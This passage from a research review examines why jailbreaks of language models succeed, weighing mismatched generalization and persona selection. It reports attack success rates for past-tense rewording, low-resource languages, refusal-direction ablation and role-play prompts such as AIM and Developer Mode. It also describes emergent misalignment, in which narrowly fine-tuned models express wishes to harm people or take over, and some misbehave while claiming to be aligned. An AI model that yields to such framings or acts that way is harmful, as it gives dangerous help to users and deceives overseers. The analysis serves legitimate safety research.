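| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 2% mixture is the most informative because the attack success rate fell by 50 percentage points while refusals of harmless requests rose by only three. Greater caution overall therefore can't explain much of the improvement. It might explain more in the other mixtures, since a model that refuses 61% of harmless borderline requests would resist many attacks of any kind.

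This is good evidence for half of the repair prediction, that adding the missing kind of input to training fixes the model's responses to that kind of input, including for requests it hadn't seen. The experiment didn't test the other half, that the repair should do little for role-play or other unrelated families of jailbreaks. It also didn't measure whether the repaired model had become too quick to refuse harmless questions about history.

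The original failure is less clearly a gap in coverage. Future-tense rewording worked less well than past-tense rewording on every model, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about the past as more innocent. Only the first explanation is clearly mismatched generalization, because in the second the model assesses such requests but does so too leniently.

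Results from OpenAI's o1 models give some support to the second reading. These models reason before they answer, yet the attack still succeeded against o1-preview on 78% of requests, though the answers tended to be less specific. In successful cases, the reasoning summary included an acknowledgment that the request might be harmful, and the model often answered because the question was historical. So the model had detected the danger but overestimated how much the historical framing reduced it. Past-tense rewording is a less pure example of mismatched generalization than Base64 encoding, because changing the tense also changes the meaning of the request a little.

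### The problem of measuring coverage

The main objection to mismatched generalization is that any jailbreak that works can be described as "outside the training distribution." The explanation is circular if researchers infer what the safety training covered only from whether the model refused. *LSR*, for example, attributes the weaker refusals in West African languages to the way safety training spreads across languages, but a drop in refusals can't show that by itself. Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the safety data of models such as GPT-4 to check what it covers.

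The objection applies less to the past-tense experiment because the experimenters set the coverage themselves. They knew which examples they had added and saw the attack's success rate fall. This is the best way to test the account, but it only shows the effect of improving coverage. The original model could still have failed for some other reason.

For languages, researchers have to rely on proxies. Aziz and colleagues sorted theirs by share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, with cut-offs at 1% and 0.1%. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, used an existing scale of language resources that runs from 0 to 5. On Qwen2.5 14B, failures to refuse lined up with it:

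| Language | Resource class | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% |

Neither measure depends on how the model behaves, so both avoid the circularity. However, five languages on one model is a small sample, and the pattern has exceptions elsewhere. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese but only 10.0% in Thai, although Japanese has the larger share of web text. Vij and colleagues found that privacy safeguards worked less well in English than in other languages.

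A bigger difficulty is that these proxies mostly measure how much text exists in each language, which affects both factors in the formula. As a language gets rarer, the model probably refuses less, but it also understands less, and the account alone doesn't predict which effect is larger. A fair test would first use harmless questions to measure how well the model reads each language. If mismatched generalization is right, then among languages the model reads equally well, those with less safety data should be more vulnerable. A developer that publishes its safety data could run this test, and the result could count against the account.

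### What fails in a rare language

Experiments on models' internals suggest that mismatched generalization is more complicated than a model never having learned to refuse in, say, Yoruba. Researchers can find a refusal direction in a model's activations, which they can remove to suppress refusals or add to cause them. If models learned to refuse separately in each language, a direction found in English should have little effect in Korean.

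Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Removing the English direction sharply increased compliance in all 14 languages they tested, across several model families. Directions found in German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well, and compliance usually approached or exceeded 90% whichever language the direction came from. Even in Yoruba, removing the English direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance from 57% to 87%, so some of its Yoruba refusals relied on the same mechanism. The models appear to have one refusal mechanism that many languages share, and requests in rare languages often fail to trigger it.

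One possible reason is that the model doesn't recognize the request as harmful. Wang and colleagues favour a version of this. They found that harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups inside the models in English, but that the groups were closer together in other languages. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B don't fit this neatly. The silhouette score, which is higher when groups are more distinct, was 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. If poor separation were the whole explanation, German would have been the more vulnerable language.

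Aziz and colleagues argue that the model often does register the harm and fails to act on it. They took a direction v that separates harmful from harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, and gave each new prompt x a harmfulness score

s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the model's internal activation at the end of the prompt. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This included several cases where the model seldom refused. In low-resource languages, however, the scores of harmful prompts were lower overall. If the model refuses when s(x) passes some threshold, a harmful Amharic prompt can outscore the harmless ones and still fall short. Adding more of v to the activations brought back many of the refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger dose.

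This makes coverage more precise, and possibly less circular. Coverage now means how strongly an input activates a mechanism that training built mostly from other inputs, which researchers can measure before the model responds. They could set the threshold using English prompts, measure the scores for prompts in a new language, predict the refusal rate in that language, and only then generate responses to check the prediction.

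Aziz and colleagues also tried a repair that didn't involve retraining the model. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language to recalibrate a small classifier, which then decided whether to add the direction or remove it. Across six low-resource languages, the average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts grew from 34 to 54.5 percentage points. So few examples could hardly have achieved this if the models had had no information about harm in these languages.

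In the rarest languages, the model may lack a usable signal. Ivanova found that adding the English direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian, which is close to Russian, but only reduced it from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik had little or no reliable effect in any language. Harmful and harmless prompts were also poorly separated in both, with silhouette scores of 0.05 and 0.07, compared with 0.36 in English. Bad translation could have caused some of this, since Ivanova used machine translation, checked it using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

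The weak point also varies between models. Of the harmful prompts that still got past the repair by Aziz and colleagues, the classifier had missed 94% of those put to Gemma. For Qwen, it had detected 68% and added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. More examples of harmful requests in the target language might fix most of Gemma's remaining failures, but Qwen would need a stronger link between detecting harm and refusing. All three models were small and used their whole network for every token. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of the Indian model Sarvam-30B, notes that nearly all such accounts of refusal come from models of this type and from English, which left open whether they also apply to multilingual reasoning models that send each token through only a few specialized parts of the network.

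## Persona selection: when the prompt changes which character answers

In the persona-selection account, refusal is a trait of a character. A model that has learned to predict text can continue it in the voice of a nurse, a con man or a helpful AI, and these characters would respond differently to a harmful request. This differs from the training-failure account, in which refusal is a habit of the model that training reinforces more strongly for some prompts than for others.

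### From simulators to the Assistant

The idea grew out of simulator theory, which began circulating in 2022. The theory separates the model, which only predicts text, from the characters whose words it predicts. Those characters can have aims that the model lacks, much as people have aims that the laws of physics lack. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) used the theory to explain jailbreaks of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named the current version in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim no originality for it and credit several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus.

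In the persona selection account, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas. Post-training then provides evidence about one of them, the Assistant. Each training example raises the weight of versions of the Assistant that would give the example's reply and lowers the weight of those that wouldn't. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further. To predict what a chatbot will do, one asks what the Assistant would do. Anthropic's shorter explanation describes the Assistant as a character in an AI-generated story, both before and after post-training.

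Three claims tend to get mixed together here:

- Models simulate characters.
- Post-training selects one character and refines it.
- Training a character to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Nardo calls this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of the video-game hero Luigi.

Persona selection can explain jailbreaks without the Waluigi effect. The explanation requires only that the model can simulate many characters, that post-training favours one who refuses, and that some character who would comply keeps a little probability. That character needn't be the Assistant's opposite, since pretraining text contains plenty of experts who answer whatever people ask them.

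The Waluigi effect is also the least well supported of the three claims. Nardo gives several reasons to expect it. Rules often appear in texts where someone breaks them. Specifying a character takes a lot of information, but once that is done, specifying its opposite takes very little more. Stories with a hero also tend to have a villain with the reverse traits. These observations about text are plausible, but they don't show how large the effect is. Nardo's main behavioural evidence was a set of transcripts in which the Bing chatbot turned hostile and never turned friendly again. People share such transcripts because something went wrong, so the transcripts are weak evidence of how often that happens.

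Nardo also argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback can't remove a bad character who behaves well during training, because such a character earns the same reward as a good one. A commenter replied that equal reward gives the bad character no advantage over the good one. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that training may fail to remove some bad characters, not that training makes them easier to reach.

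### Raising the weight of a character already present

In Nardo's view, the conversation is consistent from the start with both a well-behaved character and a badly behaved one, and the model's predictions are a mixture of the two. A jailbreak adds text of the kind that usually surrounds the badly behaved character, until that character dominates the mixture. People often think of a jailbreak as a trick played on a well-behaved character, which Nardo considers a mistake.

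Nardo wrote a new jailbreak based on this principle in March 2023 and considered its success good evidence for simulator theory. But one success without a control prompt is weak evidence, and competing objectives could also explain it.

The argument is easier to examine as arithmetic. For a prompt x, a reply y and personas k,

p(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) × p(y | x, k)

Here p(k | x) is the persona weight, and p(y | x, k) is the probability that persona k would give that reply. The prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

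p(k | x) ∝ p(k) × p(x | k)

The term p(x | k) is how likely text like the prompt is in a document where persona k speaks next, not how likely the persona is to write it, since the user writes the prompt. *R²A* (2026) uses a continuous version of the formula, replacing the sum with an integral over persona states. It also separates selecting a persona from realizing that persona in text.

Suppose there are only two personas. One has a prior weight of 0.001 and complies with 99% of harmful requests. The other is the Assistant, which has the remaining weight and complies with 1%. Without a jailbreak, the model complies with about 1.1% of harmful requests, and most of that compliance comes from the Assistant.

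The user then adds a prompt that is 500 times as likely under the complying persona. That persona's odds rise from 1:999 to 500:999, which gives it a weight of 0.33. If the reply opens with agreement, which is 99 times as likely under the complying persona, the odds rise to about 50:1 and the weight to 0.98.

| Text so far | Weight of complying persona | Chance of complying with the next harmful request |
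|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 0.001 | 1% |
| Compliant opening only | 0.09 | 10% |
| Jailbreak prompt | 0.33 | 34% |
| Jailbreak prompt, then compliant opening | 0.98 | 97% |
| Jailbreak prompt, then refusal | 0.005 | 1.5% |

The last column assumes that earlier text affects the next reply only through the persona weights.

Because the odds multiply, two pieces of evidence with modest effects can together have a large one. This would explain why attackers combine techniques. The combinations that Wei and colleagues tried are a poor test of this explanation, though, because they all included Base64, which doesn't describe a character.

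The table also shows that a refusal reduces the complying persona's weight from 0.33 to 0.005, so an attacker should do better by starting a new conversation than by arguing with the refusal.

Marks and colleagues similarly argue that once a reply has opened by agreeing, the model infers that the Assistant is probably complying and continues accordingly. Within a single reply, their explanation is hard to distinguish from the text-prediction half of the competing-objectives account. But the persona account also predicts that a model that has begun to comply will be more likely to answer a different harmful request later in the conversation.

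The formula can't be wrong because it is the law of total probability, which holds however one divides up the possible speakers. A comment under Nardo's post acknowledges that there is more than one way to divide them, which makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial" until someone chooses a division.

A real test of the persona account would fix the personas in advance. Researchers could give a pretrained model descriptions of a scrupulous speaker and an unscrupulous one, then measure how much more likely each jailbreak prompt is under the unscrupulous description than under the scrupulous one. If the account is right, the prompts with the highest ratios should work best on the safety-trained model.

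### Whether good behaviour counts as evidence

Nardo also made a stronger conjecture, that a long enough conversation will eventually collapse into the bad character even without an attacker. Good behaviour never rules out the bad character, who may be pretending, but a single statement that a good character would never make is enough to rule out the good one permanently.

Commenters objected that good behaviour still counts as evidence for the good character. One gave a toy example in which the good character always outputs A, the bad character outputs A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the good character, so after ten the odds are 1,024 to 1. Measured from the start, the chance of ever seeing a B never exceeds 50%, the bad character's initial weight, however long the conversation lasts.

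If the model predicts perfectly, its own output can't shift the personas' weights on average. In the table's example, the model's next reply after the jailbreak prompt raises the complying persona's weight to 0.98 about a third of the time and lowers it to 0.005 the rest of the time, so the average is still 0.33.

Another commenter defended Nardo by pointing out that models read a limited amount of text. If the model in the toy example sees only the last ten outputs, the bad character's weight can't fall below 1 in 1,025. Each output then has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B, so a B will eventually appear. If the bad character outputs only B from then on, the model never recovers.

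This counterargument is correct, but it matters less as the context window grows. With room for 100 outputs instead of ten, the minimum weight is about 1 in 10³⁰. The counterargument matters more if one lapse counts as stronger evidence than hundreds of good replies.

Nardo accepted that the objection might be right about the mathematics and that collapse isn't inevitable, but argued that the remaining bad characters are deceptive from the start, each with some phrase that would reveal it. Good behaviour then wouldn't be evidence for or against them, so their weight would stay the same until someone supplied the phrase. The account of jailbreaks still holds, because an attacker chooses text for its effect on the characters' weights and doesn't have to wait for the model to drift.

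### What Wolf and colleagues prove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into a theorem. They score each sentence for some behaviour on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and write the model's probability for any text s as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

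The theorem has three conditions:

- The bad component's weight α is greater than zero.
- The bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next sentence averages more than β, however much text has come before.

Under these conditions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of this length is enough:

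(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences

The proof uses a prompt sampled from the bad component itself. On average, each sentence adds at least β to that component's log-odds, so the odds become even after about log(1/α)/β sentences. If β is 2 and α is 0.001, that takes about 3.5 sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller, or one in a million, only doubles that to about 7.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common defences, under some further assumptions. If a system prompt encourages good behaviour, the attacker needs a longer prompt, with the increase roughly proportional to the system prompt's length. Choosing the best of n replies adds only log(n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies make the attack harder, so the attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

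According to the paper's abstract, no alignment process that only weakens an unwanted behaviour is safe from adversarial prompts. This applies to real models only if they meet the paper's conditions, and the mixture condition is stricter than it looks. A language model doesn't meet it just by giving almost every string some tiny probability. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its sentences regardless of what came before, no prompt can make it worse. The probability of ten bad sentences in a row is 10⁻²⁰, and it keeps shrinking as the text gets longer, so a persistently bad component can't have any fixed share of the mixture.

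In effect, the theorem assumes that bad text makes further bad text more likely. The persona-selection account claims nearly the same thing, so the theorem shows what follows from the account but isn't independent evidence for it.

The prefilling experiments on Llama 2 showed that real models do tend, to some degree, to follow bad text with more bad text. Training can weaken this tendency, as the repair by Qi and colleagues did. Because this makes the assumption itself less accurate, it may achieve more than lowering α would.

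Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. When they prompted the original model with sentences from the copy, its behaviour shifted towards the copy's after about three sentences. An aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. So the mechanism can operate in a real chat model, but the behaviours tested were agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are not much like giving instructions for a serious crime. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, while a useful answer to a harmful request usually takes many.

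In these tests, the estimated β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained model. This is relevant to the Waluigi effect because it suggests that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. Whether this helps an attacker depends on how much rarer the bad behaviour becomes. If β increases fivefold, α has to fall to its fifth power, for example from 0.1 to 0.00001, to keep log(1/α)/β the same. Wolf and colleagues leave this as an open conjecture.

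### Another character or a different Assistant

A prompt can change which character answers in two ways. It may switch the speaker, so that the model replies as, say, a criminal in a story. Or it may keep the Assistant as the speaker but change the model's estimate of what the Assistant is like. The formula covers both cases because k can stand for different characters or for different versions of one character.

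Marks and colleagues rely heavily on revision. They argue that jailbreaks with long lists of examples work by giving the model overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with every request. Nardo's "bad character" is often a revision too, in which the chatbot was secretly rebellious all along, but Nardo also uses the term for entirely new characters.

The two changes should have different effects. After a switch, other traits should change along with the refusals, including the model's tone and how it describes itself, and the refusals should return when the story ends. After a revision, the model should still describe itself as the Assistant and keep much of its usual manner, but its new willingness to comply should carry over to later requests. Success rates don't distinguish the two, so researchers would need to ask harmless questions before and after the jailbreak.

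The Assistant may also remain the active persona and play a part. Marks and colleagues allow for this kind of layering, in which one persona acts out another. The Assistant could then treat a harmful answer as harmless because it belongs to a story, even though a working recipe for poison is just as dangerous when a fictional character gives it. Such a jailbreak would be an error of judgement by the original character, which is the view of jailbreaking that Nardo rejects.

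Switching away from the Assistant may not restore full compliance, because safety training seems to affect more than the Assistant's responses. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document on producing a biological weapon, with no chat formatting, the model always changed the subject immediately.

In another test, the model completed a user's message that proposed a coin flip. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Although the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, it gave "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. It favored the outcome with the more agreeable task across many variants, while the pretrained model typically put the probability at around 50%.

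Marks and colleagues offer "persona leakage" as one explanation, meaning that the Assistant's traits spread into other text the model produces. In the worked example, leakage would lower the complying persona's 99% compliance rate. If the rate fell to 20%, the same jailbreak prompt would still raise the persona's weight to 0.33, but the model would comply only about 7% of the time. A developer could therefore make a model safer even if the prompt still changes the persona.

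### Evidence from narrow fine-tuning

Much of the evidence Marks and colleagues give comes from training, not jailbreaks. Their central example is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the model also expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world.

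To predict such an effect, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the reply in the training data. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a user's program is probably malicious or trying to sabotage the user, so training on such code makes the model more likely to play a malicious Assistant.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from changing the training prompts while keeping the code the same. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model does not become broadly misaligned. An obliging assistant would write such code on request, so doing it does not suggest malice. This result is hard to explain by the content of the replies alone, because the replies are essentially the same in both cases.

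The effect extends beyond bad behaviour. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Another model was trained on statements that an AI called Pangolin answers in German, but not on examples of German replies. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

These results support the claim that post-training shapes a character, and they make it plausible that a prompt can supply the same kind of evidence. They don't show that any particular jailbreak works this way, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and a jailbreak doesn't.

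Later work also raises doubts about what sort of character emerges. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of narrowly bad data, including risky financial advice and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, as a consistent villain might. Others produced harmful output but identified as aligned AI systems. Persona selection could explain the second group if those models had learned to play a liar or a hypocrite, but an account that allows for both an honest villain and a lying one can't predict which self-description a model will give.

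Harmful fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to separate this from a change in persona weights. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to preserve the pretrained model's questionnaire answers for many personas. If the Assistant still became more harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, a change in persona weights would be the better explanation.

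It is also unclear whether emergent misalignment brings in another character or changes the Assistant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the structure behind emergent misalignment exists before the harmful training. But the direction it extracted from the model's activations has a cosine similarity of 0.57 with the model's Assistant direction, and the paper acknowledges that the structure may have come from the Assistant.

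### How much of a model's behaviour personas explain

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask, with aims we couldn't discover by understanding the Assistant. In between, post-training may build a simple router that chooses which persona to use, and this choice could serve a goal that none of the personas has.

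The router view matters most for jailbreaks. A router might respond to superficial features of a prompt, such as particular words or formatting, rather than to how well the prompt fits each character. A jailbreak could then bring out a complying persona even though the prompt provided little Bayesian evidence for one. The formula for the reply would still hold, but the likelihood ratio would no longer predict the persona weights.

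A model can stop acting as the Assistant without taking on another persona or complying with anything. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt that consisted only of a programmer's placeholder for text to be filled in later. Claude Opus 4.5 continued it as a computer program. Models can also revert to raw text like that in their pretraining data when a user asks them to repeat one word many times.

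Refusal raises a further difficulty for persona selection. Marks and colleagues note that post-trained models contain some internal features that their pretrained versions lack, and that these often relate to refusal. One study they cite found that fewer than 1% of features were new, but even a small share matters here because a theory of jailbreaks has to explain refusal. If post-training builds part of the refusal mechanism from scratch, a jailbreak might disable that part without changing which character answers.

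*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona theory has had successes but calls it an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour. Marks and colleagues think the theory could become less useful as developers do more post-training, since this gives the model more opportunity to learn behaviour that no character in the pretraining text would show. They hadn't noticed its predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this as an impression, not a measurement.

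Defenders of the account can also explain away results that don't fit it. When a chatbot does something that no plausible character would do, Marks and colleagues often suggest that the model is trying to simulate the Assistant and doing it badly. They say this about simple arithmetic mistakes, and about optimized strings, which they think corrupt the model's portrayal. They may well be right, but if every odd reply can be put down to a bad simulation, no reply can count as evidence against the account. Its defenders would need to say beforehand which prompts should change the character and which should only make the model portray it badly.

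## Role-play prompts, which both accounts claim to explain

A typical role-play jailbreak describes a character who would answer the request. It also instructs the model to do things like stay in character, ignore company policy and put a certain label before each reply. On the competing-objectives account, the jailbreak works because instruction training makes the model likely to follow these instructions, and the label then acts as a compliant opening. The persona-selection account instead attributes its success to the character description, which makes a complying speaker more likely.

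The two readings make different predictions once someone takes the prompt apart:

| Version of the prompt | Competing objectives | Persona selection |
|---|---|---|
| Character and orders | Complies | Complies |
| Character only | Mostly refuses | Mostly complies |
| Orders only | Mostly complies | Mostly refuses |
| Scrupulous character, same orders | Mostly complies | Mostly refuses |

Supporters of either account could explain away a result that contradicts it, because orders and descriptions overlap. An order is also evidence about the speaker, since someone who obeys a rule against apologizing probably isn't the usual Assistant, and "play this character" is itself an order. The table's predictions can be tested only if both sides specify beforehand which parts of a prompt count as orders and which as description.

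### The role-play prompts of 2023

Wei and colleagues took four jailbreaks from a public website. All four were role-play prompts that combined a character with orders and a label. AIM casts the model as an immoral character, and Evil Confidant as a remorseless one. Developer Mode instructs the model to adopt a personality that ignores content policy, and a variant has the model rant about the request before answering it. The table gives the share of the 32 curated requests that got on-topic answers.

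| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Developer Mode | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Developer Mode with rant | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Evil Confidant | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Evil Confidant's instructions as system prompt | 0.88 | 0.53 | not tested |

Neither account predicts the gap between AIM and Evil Confidant on GPT-4. Both prompts describe a character without morals, and both give orders and a label, yet AIM got 24 answers and Evil Confidant got none. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against Evil Confidant, which topped one of the website's two rankings, but AIM was second in the other and still worked.

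The two Developer Mode prompts come closest to keeping the character the same while adding an order, because one of them adds a rant, which is a kind of compliant opening. Adding the rant raised the count from 25 to 31 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which slightly favours competing objectives. On GPT-4 the count went from 17 to 16.

In the last two rows, Evil Confidant failed on GPT-4 every time as a user message, but its instructions succeeded on 17 of the 32 requests as a system prompt. A supporter of competing objectives can say that the model gives more weight to instructions from its developer. A supporter of persona selection can say that developers use the system prompt to describe the Assistant, so a villain described there is stronger evidence about who is speaking. A third possibility, based on mismatched generalization, is that safety training covered this well-known prompt in user messages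 but not in system prompts.

The comparison also changed two things at once. It added the villain's instructions and removed the line in the system prompt that, in the other GPT experiments, told the model it was a helpful assistant. Keeping that line and adding the villain's instructions below it would show how much removing the line mattered. Replacing the villain's instructions with a plain order to answer everything, with no character, would test the competing-objectives reading.

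### Why Claude v1.3 resisted

Claude v1.3 gave on-topic answers in only 3 of 128 role-play attempts, all with the rant prompt. It resisted other attacks much less well, answering 15 of 32 harmful requests when they were placed among unrelated harmless writing tasks and 19 of 32 when the prompt broke up the sensitive words. Base64 encoding also worked on it.

One reading is that Anthropic trained the model on popular role-play prompts and it learned only to refuse prompts that resemble them. Another is that training strengthened the Assistant persona, so the model no longer switched to other characters.

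Wei and colleagues also sent each prompt with a harmless question, which helps a little in choosing between the two explanations. A rule triggered by the look of the prompt should block the harmless question too. A strong Assistant might decline to play a villain, but it should have no objection to the question. Claude failed to answer correctly under AIM and Evil Confidant, but answered correctly under both versions of Developer Mode. With plain Developer Mode, it also refused all 32 harmful requests, so the narrow rule can't simply be "refuse all role-play".

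This is weak evidence, however, because each prompt came with only one harmless question. Claude also failed that question when it was written in Base64, although it could answer a dozen harmful requests in that form. A failure can mean either that the model misread the prompt or that it got the answer wrong.

The other attacks are evidence against the idea that training strengthened the Assistant in general. The requests hidden among writing tasks were in plain English, so an Assistant with firmer values should have refused them. Training may still have made the Assistant harder to replace without making it better at noticing harm. If so, Claude should also have resisted unfamiliar characters.

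Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, that prompts assigning a character suited to each request raised the rate of harmful replies from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on the open-weight model Vicuna-33B. Claude 2 was the most vulnerable of the three. One would expect it to be the least vulnerable if its predecessor's resistance had come from a more stable Assistant and Anthropic had kept up that training. This favours the view that the earlier training covered little beyond familiar prompts, though Claude 2 is a different model and the requests were often much milder.

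Some role-play prompts were so mild that the result hardly counts as a jailbreak. One asked the model to describe the roles of men and women in society, which an ordinary Assistant can answer harmlessly. The reply became harmful because the character held sexist views. The model had no reason to refuse the question itself, so the prompt didn't overcome a refusal. Such cases are still good evidence that a model will take on a character's opinions, which is a large part of what persona selection claims. They do less to explain why a model would give a drug recipe when playing a character.

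All of these prompts also included an order to act as the character, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the order. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), which reports that persona prompts reduced refusals on several models and made other jailbreaks more effective, has the same limitation.

### Separating the character from the orders

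Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, took role-play prompts apart and tested the pieces. They wrote four prompts, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and historical case analysis. Each had three removable parts:

- The persona part, before the request, gave the model a professional role and an assignment.
- The scenario part put a setting around the request.
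- The instructions, at the end, set out the task, the rules and the form of the reply.

They tried all eight combinations on 457 harmful requests from two standard sets, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The wording and order of the remaining parts stayed the same, and so did the treatment of the system message. They counted refusals and harmful answers separately, with a third category for everything else. These are the averages over the three models, the two sets and the four prompts:

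| Parts included | Harmful answer | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

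A simple form of persona selection, in which naming a character is enough, explains these results poorly. The persona part of the prompt alone raised the share of requests that got harmful answers by less than four percentage points. The other two parts, without the persona, got harmful answers to about two thirds of the requests.

The competing-objectives account explains these results somewhat better, but a simple form of it also fails. A persona and scenario together, without closing instructions, got harmful answers to half the requests, compared with 26.4% for the instructions alone.

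How much each part adds depends heavily on the others. The persona added 3.7 points alone and 31.2 points when the scenario was already present. One fair way to divide the total rise of 66 points is to average each part's contribution over every order in which the three could be added. This gives about 27 points to the instructions, 24 to the scenario and 15 to the persona.

The result is different if one counts refusals. Removing the persona from the full prompt raised the refusal rate from 4.4% to 23.7%, and removing the instructions raised it to 23.6%, so the two mattered about equally for preventing refusals. But without the instructions, a quarter of replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. It seems that the role and setting can prevent many refusals, while the instructions help turn the reply into an answer to the request.

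The parts reinforce one another, which seems to support persona selection, because in that account separate pieces of evidence multiply a character's odds. If the Assistant gives harmful answers to 13% of these requests and a complying character does so for 85%, the single-part results imply that the persona part multiplies the complying character's odds by about 5.5, the scenario by 7.6 and the instructions by 18. Multiplying the relevant factors gives predicted harmful-answer rates of 38%, 53%, 59% and 78% for the last four rows of the table, compared with observed rates of 51%, 51%, 66% and 80%.

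That is a reasonable fit, but the 13% and 85% were chosen to suit the data, and the same curve would describe a safety objective that gives way under enough pressure. The largest factor in the arithmetic is also the one for the instructions, which describe a character least directly. So the reinforcement is compatible with persona selection but doesn't favour it.

The experiment is a limited test of the two accounts. The persona part includes an assignment, which is a kind of instruction, and its characters are professionals with a plausible reason to discuss harm. A character with no scruples might have had a larger effect. It also isn't obvious which account explains the scenario's effect, since a setting neither describes a speaker nor gives an instruction. All the prompts came from one team, and the three models are small. When Qwen3 14B is included in the average, the persona part still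 adds 12.4 points to the effect of the other two parts, close to the 14.4 for the original three models.

Intervening inside the model is another way to distinguish the two accounts. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which covers both transformers and language models with other architectures, describes role-play as a problem of "persona injection" rather than weak refusal. It located one direction in the model's activations for the persona and another for refusal. Suppressing the persona direction alone left a harmful-answer rate of 79.5%. Strengthening refusal alone brought the rate to 38.0%, and doing both brought it to 17.5%.

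These figures don't fit the paper's description very well. Removing the persona helped only when combined with strengthening refusal, which helped much more on its own. But strengthening refusal didn't always prevent compliance. In a version of the test that strengthened it at several layers, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, up from 13, but 28 of them explicitly went on to comply. This resembles the shallow safety alignment that Qi and colleagues described.

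Other evidence from model internals links role-play to a change of character but does not show that the change causes compliance. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to behave in an evil way. Successful jailbreaks that suited the evil persona strongly activated its direction, while direct malicious requests that failed did not. Because this compares successes with failures, the activation could result from writing a harmful reply. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a role-play jailbreak moved a Qwen model away from the Assistant persona, and ordinary how-to questions brought it back.

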